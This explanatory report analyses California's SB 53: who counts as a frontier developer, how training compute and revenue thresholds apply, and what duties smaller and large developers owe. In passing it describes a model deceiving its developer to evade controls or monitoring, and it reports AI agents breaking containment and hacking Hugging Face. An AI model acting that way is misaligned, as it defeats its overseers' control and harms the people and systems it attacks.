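# California SB 53's "frontier developer" definition and the lighter duties it carries

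## How SB 1047's single category became two classes of developer

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law that requires developers of the most compute-intensive AI models to publish information about those models and report serious safety incidents to the state. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", roughly anyone who has trained, or begun training, a general-purpose AI model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A frontier developer that, with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year is a "large frontier developer". Large frontier developers have additional duties. Most importantly, they must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The Act has no term for a frontier developer with revenues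 at or below that threshold, so this report uses "smaller frontier developer".

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, regardless of how fast the machines run. It is often measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are additions and multiplications of numbers with a fractional part. The threshold of 10^26 FLOP is a hundred trillion trillion operations.

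The enacted text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many distinctive tasks. The language model behind a chatbot meets this definition, but a system trained only to read chest X-rays does not, however much compute its training took. A foundation model trained using more than 10^26 operations is a frontier model.

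The Act defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes harm from information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form.

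### The covered model in SB 1047

Most of this vocabulary comes from SB 1047, an earlier bill by the same author, State Senator Scott Wiener, which both houses of the Legislature passed at the end of August 2024. Its duties depended on a single category, the "covered model". The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and that compute cost more than $100 million, as the developer reasonably assessed it from average cloud prices at the start of training. A separate rule applied to fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on additional data. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model.

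The main test's two thresholds, 10^26 operations and $100 million, coincide at a price of one dollar per 10^18 operations. While cloud compute costs more than that, any model over the compute threshold is also over the cost threshold. Once the price falls below a dollar, the cost threshold determines whether a model is covered, and developers can use more compute without being covered. At fifty cents, they could use up to 2 × 10^26 operations. The bill also indexed its dollar amounts to inflation and, from 2027, would have let a state agency reset the compute figures by regulation.

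The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, misstates SB 1047's compute threshold as 10^26 operations "per second". The threshold was a total number of operations. SB 1047 did use a per-second figure to define a computing cluster, which had to have a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second, and it set separate duties for cluster operators. At that speed, a cluster would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations.

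Nothing in the covered-model test looked at the developer's size. A start-up with no revenue that spent $120 million of its investors' money on one large training run would have stood exactly where the richest technology company stood, and what it owed was considerable. According to the full text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a developer had to do the following before training began:

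- put cybersecurity protections in place;
- build the capability to shut the model down promptly and completely;
- write a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy and put senior staff in charge of seeing that people followed it.

SB 1047 would have required a developer to test, before release, whether its model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer would have had to keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and it could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. It would also have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and send the Attorney General an annual statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. From 2026,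 it would have had to hire an outside auditor every year.

Under SB 1047, the penalty for a first violation could reach 10 percent of the cost of the compute used to train the model, and for later violations 30 percent. For a model trained from scratch that only just met the cost test, those limits were about $10 million and $30 million. These penalties applied only if a violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For other breaches by a developer, the Attorney General could still seek an injunction.

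### The veto and the Working Group

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, exactly a year before he signed SB 53. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) described the central dispute as whether to regulate models by their cost and computation or by the system's actual risks, and he favored the latter. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied stringent standards to even basic functions if a large model performed them, and did not consider whether a system was used in high-risk settings, involved critical decisions or used sensitive data.

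In his veto message, Newsom objected to SB 1047's test for models. He did not object there to treating rich and poor developers alike, or ask for a lighter tier. He was worried about smaller models, which are different from smaller developers, because even a smaller frontier developer under SB 53 has, or is training, a very large model. The two classes therefore do not answer the veto, and SB 53 kept the 10^26 threshold that Newsom had criticized.

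He did accept that the state should act before a catastrophe, and he asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace to lead what became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Their final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), came out on 17 June 2025. Its chapter on scope sorts possible thresholds by what they measure: the developer (head count, revenue), the resources used to make the model (compute, money), the model itself (results on tests of dangerous capabilities) or its impact (number of users). It advises policymakers to begin with the purpose of a rule, choose the measure that fits it, and then consider practical matters, such as how early a developer can know that it is in scope, how hard the quantity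 is to measure and whether an outsider can check it.

No single measure does well on all of these, so they argued against relying on one. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, fairly authoritative methods exist for measuring it, and data center operators may be able to verify it. But different kinds of model need very different amounts, better algorithms keep lowering the amount needed for a given result, and compute does not measure how widely people use the model. Developers were also moving compute from training to use, when a model works through a problem before answering, and a training threshold does not count that. Risk tests measure danger more directly, but they can be run only after the model exists, and experts had not agreed on which tests to trust. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that compute should not stand alone and that, if lawmakers used it at all,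 it might work best as an easy first filter for finding developers who deserve a closer look.

On the size of the developer, their advice cut both ways. They cautioned against generic company-level thresholds, because a small firm can build an influential and risky model. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, was their example, and they added that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI might themselves look small by a measure such as head count. A company-level test could also sweep in huge firms from other industries that were merely trying AI out. Yet they also wrote that if the aim is to encourage start-ups, an exemption based on head count or revenue may be appropriate. Both passages mattered in the fight over SB 53. (Their report describes SB 1047's threshold as $100 million in training cost, which is only half of the test.)

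### SB 53 in July 2025: one class and a revenue line

The 8 July 2025 version of SB 53 regulated one class, the "large developer", defined by compute alone as a person who had trained, or begun training, at least one foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* noted at the time that this set the bill apart from both SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act, which also had dollar thresholds. A legislative finding in the July text, absent from the enacted law, justified the choice by saying that 10^26 operations would cover only highly resourced developers spending hundreds of millions of dollars.

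The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection heard the bill eight days later, on 16 July. Its analysis for the hearing, *SB 53* (2025), sets out the amendments Wiener had agreed to. They added a revenue threshold, so that a large developer would now also need annual gross revenues above $100 million in the preceding calendar year. Staff took the figure from a transparency proposal that Anthropic had published on 7 July, and said the threshold was meant to spare smaller start-ups an undue burden. The committee passed the bill 9–0, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025).

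Staff presented the new revenue condition as a response to the Working Group's doubts about compute, but this explanation is only partly convincing. A developer had to meet both the compute and revenue conditions, so the revenue condition could only remove firms from the law's reach. That fits the Working Group's remark about shielding start-ups, but it does not address the worry that compute is a poor guide to risk. A dangerous model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations stays outside the law however much its developer earns.

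The July text's duties on developers applied only to large developers. These duties included the safety protocol, transparency reports, incident reporting, the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and even the whistleblower rules. A firm with $90 million in revenue and a model over the compute threshold had no duties under the bill. If the Attorney General found that less well-resourced developers might create substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General had to send the Legislature a proposal, but only a new statute could bring those developers into the definition.

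### The September amendments

The text of 5 September 2025 split the class in two. Anyone over the compute threshold became a frontier developer, and those also over the revenue threshold, now $500 million, became large frontier developers. The change was big enough for the Assembly to send the bill back to the same committee. In the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), the chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, opened the second hearing by explaining that members had substantially amended the bill on the floor since July. The Senate agreed to the Assembly's version by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*.

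The effect on a firm depends on its revenue. The table shows this for a developer with no affiliates whose model took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train.

| Revenue in the preceding year | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million or less | All of the bill's duties | No duties | Baseline duties |
| Over $100 million, up to $500 million | All of the bill's duties | All of the bill's duties | Baseline duties |
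| Over $500 million | All of the bill's duties | All of the bill's duties | Baseline and heavier duties |

The September text clearly lightened the duties of developers in the middle row. Under the July text, a developer with $300 million in revenue had to publish a detailed safety protocol and its risk assessments and, from 2030, undergo a yearly independent audit. Under the September text, it instead had to publish a short transparency report with basic facts about each new model, report incidents, be honest about catastrophic risk and protect whistleblowers. Developers in the top row gained duties. One with $40 million in revenue went from having none to having that same baseline, although the Act's civil penalties mention only large frontier developers.

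The July amendments counted only the developer's own revenue, while the September text also counts that of its affiliates. A laboratory earning $50 million inside a group earning billions would have been exempt under the July version but subject to the heaviest duties under the September one.

The committee's September analysis lists the changes made since July "to address opposition concerns", and many of them eased the law for every developer it had covered, including the largest. The amendments removed the audits and cut the top civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The July text had required developers to publish assessments of risk from their internal use of models, but the September text had them send the state confidential summaries instead. The law no longer covered foundation models below the compute threshold, and yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology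 replaced the Attorney General's power to redefine the regulated class. The new lower tier, by contrast, is one of the few September changes that added to anyone's obligations.

The September change was easy to miss. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups complained that the bill now covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations only if their developers had at least $500 million in revenue, and quoted the Working Group's caution about company-level thresholds. Anthropic, which supported the bill, praised its "exemptions for smaller companies". Both descriptions fit the July structure better than the September one. Staff warned that some groups might not have had time to catch up with amendments printed only days before the hearing.

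### The stated reason for two tiers

The September analysis justifies the tiers by developers' resources. The "better-resourced" large frontier developers face stricter transparency duties, while all frontier developers must meet baseline requirements for transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The analysis does not claim that smaller frontier developers build safer models. It also does not explain how the $500 million figure was derived, and presents it only as one of the concessions to opponents.

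The Act's findings support the baseline duties for all frontier developers more firmly than the lighter treatment of smaller ones. One finding, in the text that AGORA reproduces, refers to alerting the public to risks from the most advanced systems while avoiding burdens on "smaller companies behind the frontier". That phrase was already in the July text, before there were tiers, and it describes firms below the compute line more naturally than a small firm that has just trained a model above it. The findings that changed between July and September point toward wider coverage. In the July text, collective safety depended partly on "large developers" taking due care; in the enacted version, it depends partly on "frontier developers" taking care proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks. According to a new finding, voluntary reporting has been too inconsistent to protect the public,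 so mandatory, standardized reporting is needed from frontier developers, without distinction of size. Another finding, carried over from July, is that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

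## Who counts as a frontier developer

Three short definitions in section 22757.11 of California's Business and Professions Code determine whom SB 53 covers: "frontier developer" (subdivision (h)), "frontier model" (subdivision (i)) and "large frontier developer" (subdivision (j)). They are fairly easy to apply to a company that trains its own large model from scratch, but much harder to apply to one that fine-tunes someone else's model. Most published summaries pass over this difficulty.

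### The person and the start of training

The enacted text, as reproduced by AGORA, defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" and who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations of compute to do so.

The Act does not define "person", but the word must include companies, because the definition of an affiliate involves one person controlling another through intermediaries. Latham & Watkins' client alert *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) paraphrases it as "anyone". The definitions exempt no type of developer and do not mention where a developer is based. A university or nonprofit that trains a large enough model is a frontier developer, and so is an open-weight developer, which lets anybody download its model's numerical parameters (the weights). The Legislature was aware of open-weight developers,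 since it told the Department of Technology to take input from "the open-source community" before recommending changes to the definitions.

The definition of a frontier developer includes the compute a person "intends to use", so a developer that starts a training run planned for 2 × 10^26 operations is a frontier developer from the first day, perhaps months before the count passes the threshold. Without the intention clause, no one could initiate the training of a frontier model, because a frontier model is defined as one that "was trained" above the threshold and no such model exists when the run begins.

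A developer must at least have begun training to qualify, so planning alone is not enough. A developer that meant to stop at 8 × 10^25 operations but carried on past 10^26 qualifies under the words "has used". The Act has no rule for a developer that starts a very large run and abandons it early. The natural reading is that it no longer qualifies, because it has not used the required compute and no longer intends to.

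When it reviews the Act's definitions, the Department of Technology must consider, among other factors, how early a person can determine their status and whether anyone else can verify it. A developer can tell early whether the Act applies because it knows its own plans, which outsiders can't see.

### Which operations count

The threshold is a number of "integer or floating-point operations", with no adjustment for precision. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers counts as much as multiplying two 32-bit numbers, although it takes far less hardware.

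The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the better attempts) or "other material modifications". This matters for models just under the threshold, as a rough calculation shows. Engineers commonly estimate the compute of a training run as

6 × active parameters × training tokens.

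A token is a word or a piece of a word. For each token, training uses about two operations per active parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust that parameter. Active parameters are the ones the model uses for a given token, which in many large models are only some of the total.

Take a model with 400 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations.

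A model trained with 9.6 × 10^25 operations is 4 percent below the threshold of 10^26. If the developer then uses another 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, the total rises to 1.06 × 10^26, and the result is a frontier model. If the developer planned both stages from the start, it was a frontier developer on the first day of the original run.

The Act gives no guidance on several other uses of compute, and with a model this close to the line any of them could matter:

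- **Failed runs.** Suppose a fault forces the developer to discard and repeat 5 percent of the original run. Counting the discarded work brings the total, before any reinforcement learning, to about 1.01 × 10^26.
- **Synthetic data.** Suppose a model of the same size wrote 6 trillion of the training tokens. Generating text takes only the two prediction operations per parameter per token, so this costs 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (6 × 10^12) = 4.8 × 10^24 operations. Added to the original run, that again gives about 1.01 × 10^26.
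- **Distillation.** A developer can train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The definition does not mention the compute that went into the larger model.

The words "was trained using" may exclude some operations from the count. Operations whose results the developer threw away did not obviously train the final model, and generating synthetic text looks more like preparing a data set than training on it. Maldonado writes in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that New York's RAISE Act expressly covered distilled models until amendments in March 2026 replaced that language with California's. This suggests that a law needs a specific rule for distilled models in order to cover them. Still, a developer close to the compute threshold would be unwise to rely on any of these arguments.

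### Fine-tuning another developer's model

Suppose a company downloads an open-weight model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it on its own documents with another 10^22, about 1/30,000 as many. Has the company become a frontier developer?

The counting rule in subdivision (i) suggests that a company that fine-tunes another developer's frontier model has itself trained a frontier model. The rule counts the computing power used for the original training run along with the fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", and it doesn't require the preceding model to be the developer's own. The fine-tuned model is therefore a frontier model, and because fine-tuning is a form of training, the company has arguably trained it.

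But subdivision (h) requires that "the person has used, or intends to use" the threshold amount of compute, and this company used 10^22 operations, while someone else used the rest. A defender of the wider reading can answer that subdivision (h) measures compute by the "technical specifications" in subdivision (i), and that those specifications include the original run.

The definition is probably best read as counting only the company's own compute toward its status. If everyone who modified a model were credited with the original run's compute, anyone who had trained a frontier model would automatically have "used" enough, and the separate requirement about what the person has used would be redundant. Under the narrower reading, the counting rule still adds the compute from a developer's reinforcement learning and fine-tuning to that of its own original run, as in the 1.06 × 10^26 example.

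The bill's history supports the same reading. SB 1047 covered people who fine-tuned a covered model only above set thresholds of compute and cost. It would be odd for SB 53, its lighter successor, to cover everyone who adapts a large open-weight model, with no such threshold. Lawmakers can also cover modifiers explicitly when they want to. MultiState's *How States Are Approaching AI Developer Definitions in AI Legislation* explains that Colorado's AI law puts obligations on those who intentionally and substantially modify an AI system as well as on its original creators.

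The narrower reading leaves a gap, because a frontier model can have no frontier developer. If one firm trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and releases the weights, and an unrelated firm adds another 6 × 10^25, the result is a frontier model at 1.2 × 10^26. Neither firm is a frontier developer, because neither has used more than 10^26 operations itself.

Published commentary has not settled whether a company that fine-tunes someone else's model counts as a frontier developer. The clearest statement of the narrower reading is *More on SB 53*, a newsletter essay from before the bill passed. It stresses that the developer must be "this person (not someone else)" and concludes that companies fine-tuning other people's models have no obligations. A reader replied by quoting the rule for counting compute and asking why the original training run would not count.

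Lawyers' guides mostly repeat the rule for counting compute without addressing whether a developer must count compute used by another company. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* refers only to cumulative compute from initial training and later modifications. Nelson Mullins' *California SB 53* tells companies to catalogue every foundation model they have "trained, fine-tuned, or modified" and estimate its cumulative compute. A company that had modified a downloaded frontier model and followed this advice literally would conclude that it was a frontier developer. Glassman's *California's SB 53* advises "deployers" as well as developers to check whether the law applies to them, although the definition does not mention merely deploying someone else's model. Caution is reasonable in advice to clients, but none of these guides argues for the wider reading. The question also matters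 in Illinois, which now has a matching definition, according to Maldonado.

### The revenue test

The $500 million test applies to the "annual gross revenues" of a developer and its affiliates in the preceding calendar year. Gross revenue is counted before costs, so a developer can lose billions of dollars a year and still be large. The revenue need not come from AI. *More on SB 53* cites a count of about 9,100 American companies with sales above $500 million in 2024, including banks, retailers and hospital systems. Any of these that trained its own frontier model would immediately be in the upper tier.

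An affiliate is a person that controls the developer, that the developer controls, or that shares a controller with it, directly or through intermediaries. The Act does not set a percentage of shares or votes that counts as control. An ordinary minority investor would not normally qualify as an affiliate. A cloud company that owns a large minority stake, appoints directors and supplies all the developer's chips would be harder to classify, and whether it counts as an affiliate could move the developer from one tier to the other.

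Three cases show how the test works.

A start-up that raises $3 billion, earns $20 million in a year and trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations is a smaller frontier developer, because investors' money is not revenue. It would be a large frontier developer only if an investor with enough revenue controlled it.

A laboratory that earns $10 million is a large frontier developer if its parent company earns $40 billion, even if the parent has nothing to do with AI. A takeover could change a laboratory's status very quickly. If the parent bought the laboratory in June 2027, the parent would be an affiliate from then on, and its 2026 revenue would already exceed the threshold. The Act does not specify the date on which to identify affiliates, but nothing in it lets the laboratory wait until the following January.

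A hypothetical frontier developer with no affiliates has revenue of $400 million in 2026, $700 million in 2027 and $450 million in 2028. It stays in the lower tier throughout 2027, even after that year's revenue passes $500 million, because the test uses the previous year's revenue. It becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028. The definition gives it no grace period, even though it may not yet have closed its 2027 accounts. It returns to the lower tier on 1 January 2029.

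Frontier developer status has no stated end. The definition covers a person who "has trained" a frontier model, so a developer keeps the status even if it trains only smaller models afterwards. Nelson Mullins says a developer remains subject to the Act for a frontier model even if its later compute use falls below the threshold. The wording also covers models trained before the Act took effect in January 2026. A developer can therefore move between the two tiers every year, but the text gives it no way to leave both.

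### Which developers are over the lines

Developers seldom publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, does this where it can from the size of the model and its training data, or from the number of chips and the length of the run. Otherwise, it infers compute from a model's scores on standard tests. Its list from mid-2025 has 33 models at or above 10^25 operations, but only two of them, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, have a numerical estimate above 10^26. A later overview from Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as having the largest known training run.

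| Model | Developer | Estimated training compute | Epoch AI's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | about 5 × 10^26 | Not stated |
| Grok-3 | xAI | 4.6 × 10^26 | High precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 6.4 × 10^25 | Low precision |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | Meta | 5.2 × 10^25 | High precision, but preliminary |

Only the two Grok models are clearly over the threshold. Epoch AI thought the training compute for Claude Opus 4 was probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, a range that includes the threshold. When Epoch checked estimates based on test scores against models of known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size would put GPT-4.5 between 2.9 × 10^25 and 1.4 × 10^26. This may be why Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, wrote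 that October that outside analysts placed recent models from OpenAI as well as xAI over the threshold, and DeepSeek's latest models below it.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that the number of such models would grow fast, reaching about 30 by the start of 2027, or 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. These figures exclude models that don't meet Epoch's criteria for notability, and they count a base model and its later variants as one. Several of the models may come from the same company, so the number of developers may be smaller.

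Anthropic has since cast doubt on the outside estimates. In early December 2026, its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that people tend to overestimate the compute behind its models, and that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some of the most capable, took fewer than 10^26 operations. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reported the statement. According to a forum post in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the figure includes reinforcement learning, so it is close to the quantity that SB 53 counts. A commenter there noted that "most" means Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. A single model above the threshold would permanently make Anthropic a frontier developer, but its models below the threshold would still not be frontier models.

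No company with revenue of $500 million or less appears to be publicly known to have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or to have declared that the Act covers it. xAI might once have seemed to qualify as a smaller frontier developer on its own revenue, but it is now part of SpaceX, whose revenue also counts. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) predicted that only the largest developers would fall under the Act at first, and nothing public has contradicted that so far.

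The lower tier may still have members. A start-up partway through its first very large training run would already belong to it, even if it had not announced the run or registered. The criteria for either tier could also be revised. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) lists which companies to cover among the choices California faces in implementing the law, and the Department of Technology's first review of all three definitions is due by 1 January 2027.

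## What a smaller frontier developer must do and what it is spared

A smaller frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a frontier model, report certain serious incidents to the state, avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, and leave its safety staff free to blow the whistle. The first three duties are in sections 22757.12 and 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code, and the whistleblower rules are in section 1107.1 of the Labor Code. Large frontier developers have the same duties and several more. A smaller developer does not have to assess or reduce catastrophic risk. Because of the wording of the penalty clause, it also faces no fine under the Act if it ignores its duties.

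### The transparency report

Under section 22757.12(c)(1), a frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its website by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The enacted text in AGORA lists seven items that the report must contain:

- the developer's website;
- a way for a person to contact the developer;
- the model's release date;
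- the languages it supports;
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images;
- its intended uses;
- any restrictions or conditions that generally apply to its use.

Most of this information would appear on an ordinary product page. None of it concerns safety testing, so a reader could not learn from the report whether the developer had checked the model for dangerous capabilities.

Many developers already publish a "model card" or "system card" describing each new model. Under section 22757.12(c)(3), such a card counts as the report if it contains the required information.

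Under section 22757.12(f), both large and smaller developers may redact what they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must then describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. These rules matter much more to large developers, whose documents deal with security practices and dangerous capabilities, than to smaller ones, which publish information that seems unlikely to need redaction, such as a list of supported languages.

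A developer deploys a model when it lets a third party use, modify or copy the model, or combine it with other software. This includes selling access and releasing the weights, but not giving the model to an outside laboratory mainly for testing.

The Act does not define a "substantially modified" model. A large frontier developer must explain in its published framework how it decides when a modification is big enough to need a new report. A smaller developer has no framework, so it can make that decision privately.

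### Critical safety incidents

Section 22757.13(c) requires every frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" involving one of its frontier models to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster-response agency, within 15 days of discovering it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices* (2025) mistakenly assigns this duty to large frontier developers only. The statute refers to "a frontier developer", and the September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection applies the duty to any frontier developer.

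Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke the behavior.

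Davis Wright Tremaine's list omits the deception category, the only one of the four that can apply before anyone is harmed. If a thief copied a smaller developer's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft. Amendments in September 2025 narrowed the bill by limiting certain categories to incidents that result in harm.

Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, after OpenAI's AI agents broke containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the state took the position that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. That threshold does not depend on revenue, so the same event at a smaller developer would have had the same result. Ziosi and colleagues write that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. The Governor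 of California's November 2026 press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, proposes wider reporting.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the statute requires the developer to disclose it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as the police. Glassman instead describes this as a shorter deadline for notifying the Office of Emergency Services. The statute does not clearly excuse the developer from also reporting the incident to the Office within 15 days, so a careful developer would do both.

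The report gives the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Developers and members of the public submit reports confidentially through an online portal, which is linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but the Office must give the Legislature and the Governor an anonymized summary each year from January 2027. The Office may designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict, which a developer could then choose to follow instead.

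### False statements about catastrophic risk

Section 22757.12(e) bars a frontier developer from making materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk from its frontier models or about how it manages that risk. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes this ban as applying only to large frontier developers, but the statute applies it to smaller ones too. The statute also bars large developers, but not smaller ones, from making false statements about whether they are following their frontier AI framework.

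The ban applies beyond official filings, so it would cover a blog post or an interview. A smaller developer would very likely violate it by announcing that its tests found no sign that its model could help anyone make a biological weapon, when it had run no such tests. It would break no rule by saying nothing about biological weapons, because nothing requires it to discuss catastrophic risk. A smaller developer that voluntarily publishes a safety plan may later depart from it, but may not falsely tell the public that it still follows the plan, because that would be a false statement about its management of catastrophic risk.

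The exception protects a statement only if it was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. A chief executive who honestly believed that the tests had taken place, but never asked, might not meet the second requirement.

### Whistleblowers

A frontier developer of either size may not use a policy or contract to stop a "covered employee" from disclosing certain dangers and violations, and may not retaliate against an employee who does so. A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The protected recipients are:

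- the Attorney General;
- a federal authority;
- someone with authority over the employee;
- another covered employee with authority to look into the problem.

The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated the Act or that a catastrophic risk from its activities puts the public in "specific and substantial danger". For these rules, the Labor Code defines catastrophic risk in terms of foundation models, not frontier models, so an employee can also report a danger from one of the developer's smaller models.

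It is unclear how many people count as covered employees. The term excludes contractors, but the Institute for Law & AI notes that it could include anyone working on information security, or only a few members of a safety team. The San Francisco Public Press traced the narrower definition to amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, told the outlet that AI companies worried about their trade secrets and did not want whistleblowers drawing them into disputes.

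Covered employees may report a danger before any harm occurs, including the danger that a model will help someone build a weapon. The same article therefore goes too far in reporting that the law protects such warnings only when they predict a rogue-AI catastrophe. The requirement of actual injury comes from the definition of a critical safety incident, which determines which employees the law covers, not what they may report. The bar is still very high, since the danger must result from a catastrophic risk as the law defines it.

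An older law, Labor Code section 1102.5, protects other employees when they report a violation of any law, including SB 53, to the authorities or their superiors. If an engineer with no safety role told the Attorney General that a smaller developer had released a frontier model without a transparency report, the developer could not lawfully fire her for it.

The developer must also tell covered employees about their rights. It can display a notice in every workplace at all times, give new staff an equivalent notice and send one periodically to remote workers. Or it can give each covered employee written notice at least once a year and make sure they all acknowledge it.

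### The extra duties of large frontier developers

The heaviest additional duty is the frontier AI framework, a document that section 22757.12(a) requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with. It must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, how it reduces that risk, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages risk from its own internal use of models. The Act leaves the content of those policies largely to the developer. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

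A large developer's transparency report must contain the seven basic items and summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps the developer took under the framework. The developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets.

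Section 1107.1(e) requires only large frontier developers to run an internal channel through which covered employees can report concerns anonymously. The developer must give anyone who uses the channel monthly updates on the investigation. It must also share the disclosures and responses with its officers and directors at least quarterly, except with an officer or director whom the allegation concerns. ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025) advises all frontier developers to set up anonymous channels.

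In the table, section numbers beginning with 22757 belong to the Business and Professions Code, and those beginning with 1107 to the Labor Code.

| Duty | Section | Smaller | Large | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a seven-item transparency report | 22757.12(c)(1) | Yes | Yes | By deployment |
| Report critical safety incidents | 22757.13(c) | Yes | Yes | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
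| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | 22757.12(e)(1)(A) | Yes | Yes | From the start of training |
| Do not silence or punish whistleblowers | 1107.1(a)–(b) | Yes | Yes | From the start of training |
| Notify covered employees of their rights | 1107.1(d) | Yes | Yes | From the start of training |
| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework | 22757.12(a) | No | Yes | On becoming large |
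| Review the framework and publish material changes | 22757.12(b) | No | Yes | Yearly review; 30 days for changes |
| Add risk-assessment summaries to the transparency report | 22757.12(c)(2) | No | Yes | By deployment |
| Send the state summaries of internal-use risk assessments | 22757.12(d) | No | Yes | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Make no materially false statements about following the framework | 22757.12(e)(1)(B) | No | Yes | On becoming large |
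| Provide an anonymous internal reporting channel | 1107.1(e) | No | Yes | On becoming large |

### Before deployment

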